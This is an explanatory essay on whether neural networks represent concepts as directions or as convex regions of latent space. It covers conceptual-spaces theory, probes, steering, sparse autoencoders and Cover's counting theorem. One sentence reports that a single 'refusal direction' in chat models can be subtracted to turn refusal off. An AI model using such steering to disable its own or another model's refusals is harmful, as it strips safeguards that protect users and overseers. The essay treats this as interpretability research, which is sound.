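# Concepts as bounded regions of a neural network's latent space

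## Activations, directions and boundaries

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of numbers in between. Training adjusts the program's internal settings, called weights, until the outputs are good, but nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers should represent. Yet a network that can tell birds from boats must contain something that functions as the concept "bird". Interpretability researchers study the insides of trained networks, and most of their current work on language models treats a concept as a direction in the space of those intermediate numbers. Another proposal, which resembles the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of human concepts, is that a concept corresponds to a region of the space and is defined by the region's boundaries.

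### From an input to a point

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in one list of numbers and produces another. As *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes, a layer usually multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed list, and applies the same simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A single entry of the output is a neuron, and the whole list that a layer computes for one input is the activation at that layer.

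Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. Similarly, a list of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the same formulas for lengths, angles and flat surfaces apply. A layer's latent space, or activation space, is the space of all its possible activations.

Language models are nearly all transformers, a design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running activation for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running activation the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each reads from it, computes an update and adds the update on:

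new activation = old activation + attention update + feed-forward update

At any depth, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

The individual entries of the stream have no special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing what the model does. There is therefore little reason to expect a single entry, such as number 1,207, to represent "bird", so researchers look for directions or regions instead.

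The last step turns the final activation into a prediction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) describes this step as rescaling the activation, then multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the only candidates were "are", "is" and "were", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

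### A drawing in two dimensions

In a plane, an arrow from the origin to the point (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and marks a direction. We find the dot product of the arrow with any point by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For the point (3, 1) this gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and for (1, 1) it gives 1.4. Since the arrow has length 1, the dot product measures how far along the arrow's direction the point lies.

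Many points share the same value. The point (−1, 4) is far from (3, 1) but also scores 2.6, as does every other point on the line through them, which is perpendicular to the arrow. A direction therefore divides the plane into parallel lines of equal score and orders points by their scores. If the direction stands for "bird", then (3, 1) is more birdlike than (1, 1), but both could be birds, or neither, because we haven't yet defined a boundary between birds and everything else.

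A threshold on the dot product creates a boundary. If the threshold is 2, the boundary is the line where the dot product equals 2, with (3, 1) on one side and (1, 1) on the other. In three dimensions the boundary is a plane, and in more than three it is a hyperplane. The points on one side of it form a half-space.

A direction needs a threshold to define a concept's region, and setting that threshold to zero is still a choice, because the points it picks out depend on where the origin is. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) shows that the origin can be moved to make every concept's threshold zero if a single point lies on all the boundaries. Such a point always exists if no direction is a combination of the others, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 such directions. A model with more concepts than dimensions will therefore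 generally have thresholds that no shift of the origin can set to zero. Xiong also considers a graded version, in which membership rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as a point moves along the direction. This version still needs a threshold, which is where membership passes one half.

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A crescent is not convex, and neither is a pair of separate blobs. A half-space is convex because if two points both score above 2, every point between them has a score between theirs, and so above 2 as well. The overlap of convex sets is also convex. We can add two more boundaries to the sheet by keeping only the points left of the vertical line at 4 and below the horizontal line at 4. The three half-spaces then overlap in a triangle with corners at (4, 4), (4, −0.5) and (−2, 4). This triangle is a polytope, a region enclosed by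 flat faces.

The output step of a language model divides its activation space with boundaries like these. To get the difference between the scores of "are" and "is", the model's rescaled final activation is multiplied, as a dot product, by the difference between the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. "Are" is more likely than "is" in the half-space where this dot product is positive. Comparing "are" with every other token gives one half-space each, and "are" is the most likely token overall in their intersection, which is convex and has flat sides. This follows from the arithmetic for tokens at the output, but it does not establish how the model represents a concept such as "bird" in earlier layers.

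### Reading an activation and changing it

Researchers investigate those earlier layers mostly with two tools, probes and steering. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Levine's example uses the activation at the last token of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". A linear probe for grammatical number consists of a direction and a threshold, fitted to labelled examples so that the activation's dot product with the direction exceeds the threshold when the subject is plural. Steering changes the activation during the run to change the output. In this example, researchers would add a vector to the activation and check whether "are" becomes more likely relative to "is".

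A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which concept the researcher chooses to test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%. The earlier probes did badly because of the choice of concept, so it would have been wrong to conclude from them that no flat boundary separated the pieces.

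A successful probe shows that information can be read from the activations but, as Lee and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that later layers use it. Steering gives more direct evidence of whether they do, but the researcher has to estimate the steering vector, often by subtracting the average activation on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a vector estimated from a finite set of examples can pick up other factors that happen to vary along with the target.

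The best-known case in which both tools point the same way is refusal. Andy Arditi and colleagues found, in several publicly released chat models, a single direction that predicts whether the model will decline a request and that turns refusal on or off when they add or subtract it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object to treating such a direction as the concept itself, because a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Stretching the horizontal axis of the drawing to twice its length shows the difference. A steering vector of (1, 1) stretches with the space and becomes (2, 1), while a probe of (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give every point the same reading as before. The two arrows no longer coincide, although only the units on one axis have changed.

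Stretching, slanting or shifting the latent space without flattening it keeps half-spaces as half-spaces and convex sets convex. These changes can alter the angle between two concept directions, so a claim that the directions are at right angles depends on the choice of coordinates in a way that a claim about convexity does not.

### The sparse-feature account

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model represents concepts as directions in latent space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that adding a concept's direction to an activation should shift the model's behaviour to match, and that the dot product with that direction should measure roughly how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version covers some. There are counterexamples to the strong version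 (some models place the days of the week around a circle, for instance), and Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings. The weak version is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a given counterexample was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim name one model, one layer, one concept and one set of data. The concept then counts as linearly represented if there is a matrix *W* and a constant *b* such that *Wh* + *b* predicts it from the activation *h* to within a stated error. For a yes-or-no concept, *b* acts as a threshold, so this definition in terms of directions also includes a boundary.

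Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in very small networks that had to represent five input features in two dimensions. When many features were active at once, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When features were rarely active, it began to store extra ones, which caused some interference. Levine describes five directions that form a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 1.31. If only feature 2 is active, the reading for feature 1 is 0.31 instead of zero. A threshold of 0.5 would filter out that false reading, and a negative constant added before the ReLU has a similar effect in the toy networks. The threshold would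 fail if both neighbours of feature 1 were active together, because their contributions add up to 0.62, so the scheme works only while few features are active at a time.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, when few features are active, an exponential number can be both stored and read back linearly. It seems clear that superposition is possible in large language models, but less certain that it actually happens in them, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but this can also happen when a network has spare neurons.

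If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, it should be possible to recover the stock. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, list the assumptions behind it: the model computes many features of its input, each feature has a single direction, the activation is their weighted sum, and most of the weights in that sum are zero at any moment. The encoder takes an activation *h* and computes one number for each entry in its dictionary,

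*zᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*)

where *wᵢ* is a direction and *bᵢ* a constant, both learned. The list of these numbers is the sparse code. It is usually several times longer than the activation, but nearly all of it is zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up dictionary directions *dᵢ* in the amounts the code gives:

*ĥ* = *b* + *z₁d₁* + *z₂d₂* + …

The training loss is the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* plus a penalty λ(*z₁* + *z₂* + …), where a larger λ forces a sparser code. Designers usually fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking all its codes and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the codes any sparser. The penalty also tends to make codes too small, which some later designs avoid by learning a cut-off for each feature or by keeping only the *k* largest entries.

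The literature calls a dictionary entry of this kind a feature, and in practice people treat it as both a direction and a set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, observe that researchers decide what a feature means by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly. Researchers therefore choose the label "bird" from a set of inputs but apply it to a direction. The constant *bᵢ* connects the two by fixing which activations switch the feature on.

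For a single half-space the difference hardly matters, because a point that moves further along the direction only gets deeper inside. It matters much more when the region also ends somewhere along that direction. In the drawing, (3, 1) lies inside the triangle. Moving it two units along the arrow takes it to (4.2, 2.6), which raises its dot product from 2.6 to 4.6 but puts it outside the triangle. If "bird" is the direction, the point is now more of a bird, even though it would no longer be a bird if the concept were the triangle. Is a concept in a network better described by how far an activation lies along a direction, or by which region it lies in?

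## Concepts as regions of a similarity space

The idea that a concept is a region began in psychology, with the problem of learning from a single case. An animal that falls ill after eating a berry will probably never find another of exactly the same colour and size, so the experience is useful only if the animal applies it to similar berries. In 1987 Roger Shepard argued that a learner should treat such a berry as one point in a larger region of harmful berries. Gärdenfors later proposed that such regions are convex, and most of the debate since has been about that proposal.

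### From one example to a region

Shepard's evidence came from experiments in which people or animals learned a response to one stimulus, such as a coloured light, and were then tested on others. Multidimensional scaling turns the results into a map on which stimuli lie close together if learners tended to treat them alike. The probability of the learned response falls with distance from the original stimulus, steeply at first and then more gently. The curve is close to exp(−*d*/*k*), where *d* is the distance and *k* is a constant.

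Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain the curve as follows. Objects belong to kinds whose members share consequences, such as being poisonous. A learner who finds one poisonous object can infer that it lies in some region of poisonous objects, but doesn't know the region's position, size or shape. The learner should therefore judge a second object by the probability that a random region containing the first also contains the second.

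If the stimuli differ only in pitch, they lie on a line and the region is an interval. Suppose its length is 2, 4 or 8, with equal probability, and that every position covering the first tone is equally likely. An interval of length 4 then also covers a tone 1 unit higher in three quarters of its possible positions. Averaged over the three lengths, the probability that the region covers a second tone is 71% at a distance of 1, 42% at 2, 17% at 4 and 8% at 6. It falls quickly and then levels off, as in the experiments. Shepard showed that any reasonable choice of probabilities gives a roughly exponential curve, and that the curve is exactly exponential if the learner assumes as little as possible about the region's size.

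Every interval in this example has sharp ends, but the response still fades with distance because the learner doesn't know where the ends are. A graded response is therefore compatible with a sharply bounded concept. Shepard and Kannappan simulated the accumulation of evidence using a network with 20 inputs arranged along a line. When five neighbouring inputs had the consequence and the rest did not, the response approached 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. Learning took longer when the five were scattered among the others.

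This argument supports treating concepts as regions rather than single points, but it places few constraints on the regions' shape. Shepard's working assumption was only that a region is connected, meaning that a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points, so a region could be a crescent.

### Conceptual spaces

In Gärdenfors's theory, the space is made up of quality dimensions, which are respects in which people compare things, such as temperature, pitch or brightness. Psychologists call dimensions integral when people cannot perceive one without the others, as with the hue, brightness and saturation (intensity) of a colour. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that people can separate from all others. Colour is a domain with three dimensions, and temperature is a domain with one. A conceptual space consists of one or more domains and a measure of distance under which similar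 objects are close together.

Gärdenfors (2024), in *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, defines a property, such as "red", as a convex region of a single domain. A concept is a bundle of convex regions in several domains, together with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the domains are correlated. "Bird" would combine regions of shape, size, sound and movement with the information that wings, feathers and beaks tend to occur together. The theory predicts, for example, that no language should have a basic colour word that means "green or orange", since yellow lies between the two.

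The claim that each property is convex in its own domain is weaker than the claim that a whole concept is convex in the combined space. If "bird" allowed every combination of a permitted size with a permitted shape, its combined region would be convex whenever the size and shape regions were. But correlations between size and shape rule out some combinations, and the remaining region could take almost any form, including a non-convex one.

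### Arguments for convexity

One argument for convexity starts from prototypes. People judge some members of a category to be more typical than others (robins are more typical birds than penguins), and the prototype is the most typical member. If people assign each new object to the category with the nearest prototype, measured by ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, then each category is a convex region.

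Take three prototypes in a plane: A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (2, 4). The squared distances of a point (*x*, *y*) from them are:

from A: *x*² + *y*²

from B: *x*² + *y*² − 8*x* + 16

from C: *x*² + *y*² − 4*x* − 8*y* + 20

The terms *x*² + *y*² appear in all three lines, so they cancel in any comparison. The point is nearer to A than to B if *x* < 2, and nearer to A than to C if *x* + 2*y* < 5. Each condition describes a half-space, and A's region is where the two half-spaces overlap, so it is convex. The regions of B and C are convex for the same reason. The three regions meet at (2, 1.5), which is 2.5 units from each prototype.

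The squares cancel in the same way for any number of prototypes and dimensions. The resulting division of a space into convex cells is called a Voronoi tessellation. The cells can also be described in terms of directions, since a point *p* belongs to the prototype *a* for which *a* · *p* − ½|*a*|² is largest, where |*a*| is the length of *a*. Each category's score is therefore a dot product plus a constant, much like the score a language model's output step gives each token.

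Prototypes could also make concepts quick to learn. Gärdenfors suggests that a learner could set each prototype to the average of the examples seen so far. The geometry of the space then determines all the boundaries, so three examples of each of three categories would be enough to classify every point. This might help explain how children learn nine or ten words a day, often from a single example of a word's use. The argument assumes that the child already has a suitable space, and it doesn't explain where that space comes from.

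A related argument is that convexity helps learners generalise from few examples. If a learner knows that two shades are both "red" and that the category is convex, they can infer that every shade on the line segment between them is also red. This inference is no more reliable than the assumption of convexity, so the argument shows only that convex categories would be useful.

The argument from communication doesn't start by assuming prototypes. The linguist Gerhard Jäger modelled a game in which a speaker sees a colour and chooses one of a few words, and a listener guesses the colour from the word. Both score higher the closer the guess is to the actual colour. The listener does best to associate each word with one central point, and the speaker does best to choose the word whose point is nearest the colour. Players who repeat what has worked end up dividing the colours into a Voronoi tessellation.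 However, its cells are convex because the model measures closeness by Euclidean distance, so the model isn't independent evidence that real categories are convex.

### Evidence from colour

Colour is the best test, because researchers have mapped the geometry of perceived colour separately from the words for it. Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes a project that collected colour names from an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. Jäger used these data to test whether colour categories are convex in CIELab, a space designed so that Euclidean distance matches people's judgements of similarity. The categories were convex in all the languages, with negligible deviations. Jäger first simplified the data with principal component analysis, which keeps the main patterns of variation and discards the rest, so the result applies to each language's smoothed categories.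 Individual speakers' categories may deviate more from convexity.

There is less evidence for domains other than colour. The philosopher Igor Douven built a space of vessel shapes and asked people which ones were bowls and which were vases. For nearly every participant, the smallest convex region containing all the shapes they called bowls contained no shape they had declined to call a bowl. This extends the finding to the shapes of everyday objects, although shape is only one of the domains that make up a concept such as "bowl".

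If convex categories are common because they are easy to learn, artificial learners should also learn them more easily. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) describe their 2020 test of this prediction. They generated many artificial colour vocabularies, each dividing CIELab space into seven categories. They measured a category's degree of convexity as its size divided by the size of its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it. They then trained neural networks to name colours and measured accuracy on unseen colours after a fixed amount of training. Accuracy rose with convexity, and convexity predicted accuracy better than other simple geometric properties did. The networks received colours as points in a space that already reflected how similar colours look to people, so the experiment did not test the shape of the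 regions that a network forms in its own latent space.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik review studies that compared rules with one limit, such as "at least 3", to rules with two, such as "between 3 and 6". Both kinds are convex. Adults learned the one-sided rules more easily than the two-sided ones, and in one set of experiments they learned the two-sided rules more easily than non-convex ones. In a large word-learning experiment published in 2026, however, "between 3 and 6" had an advantage over "an even number" only once the analysis controlled for participants' learning strategies. Baboons found one-sided and two-sided rules equally easy, and both easier than non-convex ones. A one-sided rule is the one-dimensional version of a half-space, which a direction and a threshold describe completely. Convexity seems to help learners, but adults most clearly prefer the kind of region that the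 direction account already handles well.

### Objections to convexity

Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that none of the usual arguments shows that concepts must be convex. Prototypes, for example, support only a weaker condition. Suppose P is the nearest prototype to an object O. A ball around O that just reaches P has no other prototype inside it. If O moves part of the way straight towards P, a new ball that just reaches P fits inside the old one, so P is still the nearest prototype. The category therefore contains the whole line segment from each member to the prototype. Such a region is called star-shaped and need not be convex, as a five-pointed star shows.

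Whether the regions are convex, and not just star-shaped, depends on how distance is measured. For dimensions that people perceive separately, such as age and height, psychologists often prefer city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension. If two prototypes lie at (0, 0) and (4, 2), then by city-block distance the points (2.5, −1) and (0.5, 5) are both nearer to the first prototype, but their midpoint, (1.5, 2), is nearer to the second, so the first prototype's region is not convex. Even for integral dimensions, the Euclidean measure may not fit exactly. Hernández-Conde cites an experiment in which the best-fitting measure lay between city-block and Euclidean, which would make the boundaries bend slightly.

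Euclidean distance isn't enough either if some categories count for more than others. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but only one fox might need a stronger resemblance before calling an animal a fox. Hernández-Conde models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples seen of that category. With one example the factor is 2, and with hundreds it is close to 1. If the dog prototype is at (0, 0) and the fox prototype is at (4, 0), the fox region shrinks to a disc surrounded by the dog region. The points (2, 0) and (9, 0) then both count as dogs, even though the fox prototype lies between them.

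Replying in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors accepts most of this mathematics but denies that it harms the theory. He argues that convexity was never supposed to follow from prototypes alone; "long" and "heavy", for instance, have no prototypes but still occupy convex regions. He treats convexity as an empirical prediction, which is more informative because it could fail. He also knows of no psychological data that support the weighted rule. This seems a fair answer to the charge that convexity is unproven, but the evidence still comes mostly from a few perceptual domains.

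Correlations between dimensions cause a more specific difficulty. With city-block distance, a point is "between" two others if it lies anywhere in the box with those two at opposite corners, so only boxes with sides parallel to the axes are convex. Older children tend to be taller, but a box for "child" in a space of age and height has to include two-year-olds as tall as teenagers. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018) therefore replaces convex regions with star-shaped ones that have fuzzy edges. These regions can follow the correlation, but predicting that concepts are star-shaped is weaker than predicting that they are convex. The child example is also debatable, since an unusually tall child is still a child.

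Disjunctive concepts ("this or that") are a problem even for the star-shaped version. Apples can be red or green, and Hernández-Conde points out that swans can be black or white, with no grey ones in between. Gärdenfors replies that colour doesn't help to define "swan", so a yellow bird that was otherwise like a swan would still be one. That is plausible for swans, but without a rule for which domains define a concept, a defender could drop any domain in which the region splits into separate parts. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis has the same problem. Broad categories such as "furniture" are harder to accommodate, because there may be no series of objects from a sofa to a floor lamp in which every step is recognisably furniture.

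Relational concepts don't fit easily into a space of single objects. "Taller than" is a half-space in a space of pairs of heights, not a region of single heights. Gärdenfors represents many verbs as changes, or arrows from one point to another. Hernández-Conde objects that if the starting and finishing states are regions, a verb must connect one whole region to another, and it is unclear whether the resulting set is convex.

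Vague boundaries turn out to be easier to accommodate. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, give each point *z* a degree of membership *C*(*z*) between 0 and 1, and require that for any two points *z* and *z′*, and any *p* between 0 and 1,

*C*(*pz* + (1 − *p*)*z′*) ≥ *C*(*z*)^*p* × *C*(*z′*)^(1 − *p*)

If two points have memberships of 0.9 and 0.4, the point halfway between them must have a membership of at least √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A bell-shaped curve satisfies this condition. The points above any chosen level of membership then form a convex region, so a vague concept becomes a set of nested convex regions, one for each level, with no single correct boundary.

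### Natural boundaries and thingspace

A convex concept isn't necessarily natural, even if all natural concepts are convex. "Not black" is as convex in colour space as "red" but much less informative. The choice of dimensions also matters, as a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows. Something is "grue" if it is green when observed before a certain date and blue when observed afterwards, and "bleen" if it is the reverse. In a space of colour and time, "grue" jumps from green to blue at that date, so it isn't convex, and Gärdenfors used this to exclude it. But if the colour axis runs from grue to bleen instead, "grue" is an unbroken band and "green" jumps. Convexity can therefore exclude "grue" only if something else, such as human perception, has already determined the axes. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, note that proponents of the framework tend to equate what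 is natural for human cognition with what is natural without qualification.

Another approach is to base the boundaries on which properties occur together in the world. Most combinations of properties that could define an animal never occur, and a useful concept picks out one that does. Many readers in AI alignment know this idea from 2008 blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* imagines a space with a dimension for every property, in which each object is a point and similar objects form clusters. A word refers to a cluster, and a definition only helps people find it, so an unusual object can belong to the cluster without fitting the definition. *Where to Draw the Boundary?* argues that a boundary can be wrong, for instance when a list of fish includes dolphins. Other posts in the series recommend drawing simple boundaries around areas where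 objects are unusually dense.

This account explains why concepts such as "bird" are useful for prediction. Feathers and beaks occur together, so someone who sees the feathers can expect the beak. The account also applies to concepts that span many domains, where the case for convexity is weakest. But a dense cluster need not be convex. Density also depends on the coordinates, because stretching one part of a space spreads out the points in it.

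### Psychological spaces and neural networks

Gärdenfors's spaces have few dimensions, each with a meaning that people can name, and similarity judgements determine the distances between points. A language model's residual stream may have thousands of dimensions, its individual entries have no special role, and nobody has calibrated its distances against human judgement. A model could still represent concepts as convex regions, but the arguments above don't show that it does. The prototype argument, for instance, applies only if later layers sort activations by their distance from prototypes.

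Training can produce more interpretable dimensions if researchers supply the domains. Tull and colleagues trained a network on images of simple shapes labelled with their colour, size, shape and position. The network's representations of the colours reflected the order of the spectrum. Language models are trained to predict text without such labels.

A similar gap separates psychological spaces from the brain. In *Spaces in the Brain*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) describe cells in the motor cortex that each respond most strongly to one direction of movement. Adding up the cells' preferred directions, weighted by their responses, gives the direction of the movement. This reduces a code with as many dimensions as there are cells to only a few dimensions. Balkenius and Gärdenfors propose that psychological spaces arise from neural activity through reductions like this one, which preserve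 similarity.

Concept regions in a network might also become visible only after such a reduction. If the reduction is linear, so that each new coordinate is the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector, a convex region in the small space corresponds to a convex region in the full space, which extends infinitely in every direction the reduction ignores. If the reduction is curved, the corresponding region may not be convex. A region that is convex at one layer may also not be convex at the next, because functions such as ReLU can bend the space between layers.

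The number of dimensions also affects what a convexity test can show. Douven's test could have failed, because in a space of few dimensions a convex region around the bowls could easily have included a vase. In 4,096 dimensions, none of 1,000 activations will generally lie inside the convex hull of the others, so if researchers split them into two groups at random, both groups would pass.

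## What would show that a concept region exists

A network's activations for photographs of birds form a set that we could call the region for "bird", but its activations for photographs taken on a Tuesday also form a set. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) defines a visual concept as any set of images that share some attribute, and its representation as the set of activity patterns for those images. Every attribute has a representation in this sense, so we still have to test whether the grouping plays any part in the network's own processing.

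### Regions in the model and regions in the labels

A network that labels photographs has a decision region for each label, consisting of the activations that lead it to output that label. These regions exist in the model, but every classifier has them, whatever it has learned. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) proves that the decision regions at the last layer before a softmax output are always convex, by the same argument that shows a language model's token regions are convex. The proof also applies to a network with random weights, so convexity at that layer is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

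The region depends on whether a researcher or the model labels the photographs. If a network classifies penguins as fish, their activations belong to "bird" under the researcher's labels but not under the model's. Tětková and colleagues use the model's labels because they want to study the model's decisions. However, their pretrained networks had not learned the relevant classes, so they first trained a linear classifier on the last layer to supply the labels. The researchers chose these classes, so a good result for these networks shows only that their activations suit them.

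### Counting the labellings

In a space of thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any two groups in a small sample. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labellings a flat boundary can produce. Take the four corners of a square. There are 16 ways to label each corner "bird" or "other", and a straight line can produce 14 of them. The two exceptions are the labellings in which each corner matches the opposite corner and differs from its neighbours. For *N* points in *n* dimensions, the number is

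2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *n*)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For four points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The points must be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space.

Cover's proof adds the points one at a time. Any boundary that separates the old points puts the new point on one side, so each old labelling extends in at least one way. A labelling extends in both ways if some boundary that produces it passes through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Counting these labellings is the same problem with one dimension fewer, so the totals can be calculated from smaller cases.

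With 500 points in 4,096 dimensions, the sum counts every possible choice from 499 things, so it equals 2⁴⁹⁹. Doubling it gives 2⁵⁰⁰, the number of all labellings. This can also be shown more directly. Finding a direction and threshold that score every bird +1 and everything else −1 means solving 500 equations in 4,097 unknowns, which has a solution when the points are in general position. A researcher could therefore shuffle the labels at random and still find a flat boundary that separates all 500 activations by their new labels.

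The guarantee holds for up to 4,097 points. Beyond that, the proportion of labellings that a flat boundary can produce equals the probability of at most 4,096 heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is about 98% for 8,000 points, exactly half for 8,194 and about 1% for 8,400. Cover called 8,194, roughly two points for each adjustable weight, the separating capacity. Perfect separation would therefore be strong evidence against random labels with 20,000 activations, but no evidence with 500.

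These figures assume that the activations spread through all 4,096 dimensions. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the activations lie in a flat subspace, the theorem applies with the subspace's smaller dimension. With 100 dimensions, the capacity is only 202 points, and a random labelling of 500 points would almost never be separable. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to data made up of several flat or curved pieces, and finds that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. A single curve can wind through many dimensions, so data that vary in only one respect may still be separable under almost any labelling.

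The theorem also sets no minimum width for the gap between the groups. Activations that lie even slightly off a subspace can be in general position again. A boundary then exists for every labelling of a small sample, but it may have to pass extremely close to some of the points.

### Five tests

A non-trivial claim that a concept is a region must be tested against two alternatives. One is that the concept is a graded direction, as in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), where a coefficient for each direction measures the degree to which the concept is present. The other is that the grouping exists only in the observer's labels. The table gives the predictions of all three views for five tests.

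| Test | The concept is a region | The concept is a graded direction | The grouping is only in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of unseen examples | Better than for random labels | Better than for random labels | No better than for random labels |
| Sharp change | Little change, then a steep change at the boundary, then little again | Steady change along the direction | No change tied to the boundary |
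| Simple shape | Simpler than for random groups, possibly closed on several sides | A half-space, once someone sets a threshold | No simpler than for random groups |
| Causal effect | A step across the boundary matters more than an equal step inside | Equal steps along the direction have equal effects | A step across the boundary has no special effect |
| Agreement | The same activations fall inside, whatever the sample, method or coordinates | The same ordering of activations | The boundary varies with the sample, and methods that don't use the labels miss it |

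A concept region and a concept direction would produce the same results on unseen examples and nearly the same results on agreement. If the region is a half-space, the two would also have the same shape. A concept can therefore pass these three tests without providing evidence for a region over a direction. Only a sharp change, an uneven causal effect or a region closed on several sides would favour a region.

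### Unseen examples and control labels

A flat boundary can produce every labelling of 501 points. So some boundaries that fit 500 random labels put the next activation on one side, and others put it on the other. A probe can predict labels for unseen examples only if the labels follow some pattern in the activations. Accuracy on unseen examples is therefore much better evidence than accuracy on the training sample, but the pattern the probe finds may not be the concept.

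*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) demonstrates the problem using ELMo, an early language model. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from ELMo's activations. As a control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. On unseen sentences, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy for the real parts of speech and 71.2% for the random tags. The probe could predict the random tags, which correspond to no concept, by recognising individual words and recalling their tags.

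Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which here is 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Such a probe can fit a "region" to almost any list of words. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but more selective, so accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently.

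A region may exist even when selectivity is low, since a probe that could memorise random tags may still have found a real category. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that random tagging is a fairly trivial task that a lookup table can solve. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the language model had random weights, so the control measures the representation as well as the probe.

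A stricter test would hold out whole words. If researchers fit the boundary to "robin", "gull" and "owl" and test it on "heron" and "wren", memorised tags can't improve the result. This matters for *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), which infers "concept activation regions" in an image generator from a plot of clusters. The experiment used ten concepts and 50 prompt templates. The prompts for different concepts differed only in the concept word, so separate clusters would appear even if the activations encoded only which word was in the prompt. "Horse", "pony" and "donkey" are close together, which suggests that the activations also reflect meaning, but the concepts were chosen for illustration and the plot has no control labels.

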